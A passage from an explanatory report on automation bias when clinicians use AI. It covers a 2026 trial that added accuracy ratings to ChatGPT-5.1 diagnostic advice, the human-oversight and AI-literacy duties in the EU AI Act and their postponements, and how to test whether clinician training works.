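Training may work better if the system also signals which recommendations need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial with 72 physicians who had AI training. They worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

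Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, which was meant to set their expectations, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three different language models.

Physicians who saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not separate the effects of the general figure and the case-by-case ratings. The ratings seem more useful for deciding which recommendations to check, because the general figure was the same for good and bad ones. The display needed no adapting to individual physicians, so a generic system could provide this help.

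Every physician had already taken an AI course, so the display added to training rather than replacing it. The trial can't show whether physicians would still judge advice better after losing the ratings. If they come to depend on the traffic light, a wrong green signal could be especially dangerous.

### What the EU requires people to know

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limitations, interpret its output and decide not to follow it. The system should also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

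Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft have separate EU safety laws, so most of the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly.

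Article 4 concerns AI literacy more generally. As adopted in 2024, it required providers and organisations using AI to do what they could to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping this requirement and having the Commission and national governments encourage AI literacy measures instead. Employers therefore need to check the amended article before relying on the 2024 wording.

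Awareness can change behaviour. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, warnings reduced the bias that lay people adopted from an AI system, and the researchers found no evidence that the type of AI error affected how well the warnings worked. But awareness doesn't guarantee a good decision. The Berlin experimenters had warned their students about the aid, and some students still followed its wrong diagnoses. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, points out that time pressure and a high workload make clinicians more susceptible to automation bias. A doctor who knows about the risk may still have no time to check a recommendation.

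Many organisations would need to do more just to teach the basics. *Implementation of AI in oncology*, a 2026 review, found that most projects gave users little or no formal training. In one project, trainee surgeons watched a one-minute video before using the AI. A certificate for watching it would not be evidence that they could recognise a wrong recommendation.

A hospital could test this in simulated cases, where a wrong recommendation cannot harm a patient. It would use the two-step procedure to measure how often each clinician accepts good advice (RAIR) and resists bad advice (RSR). Randomly assigning clinicians to be tested either before or after the course would show whether the course changed either rate.
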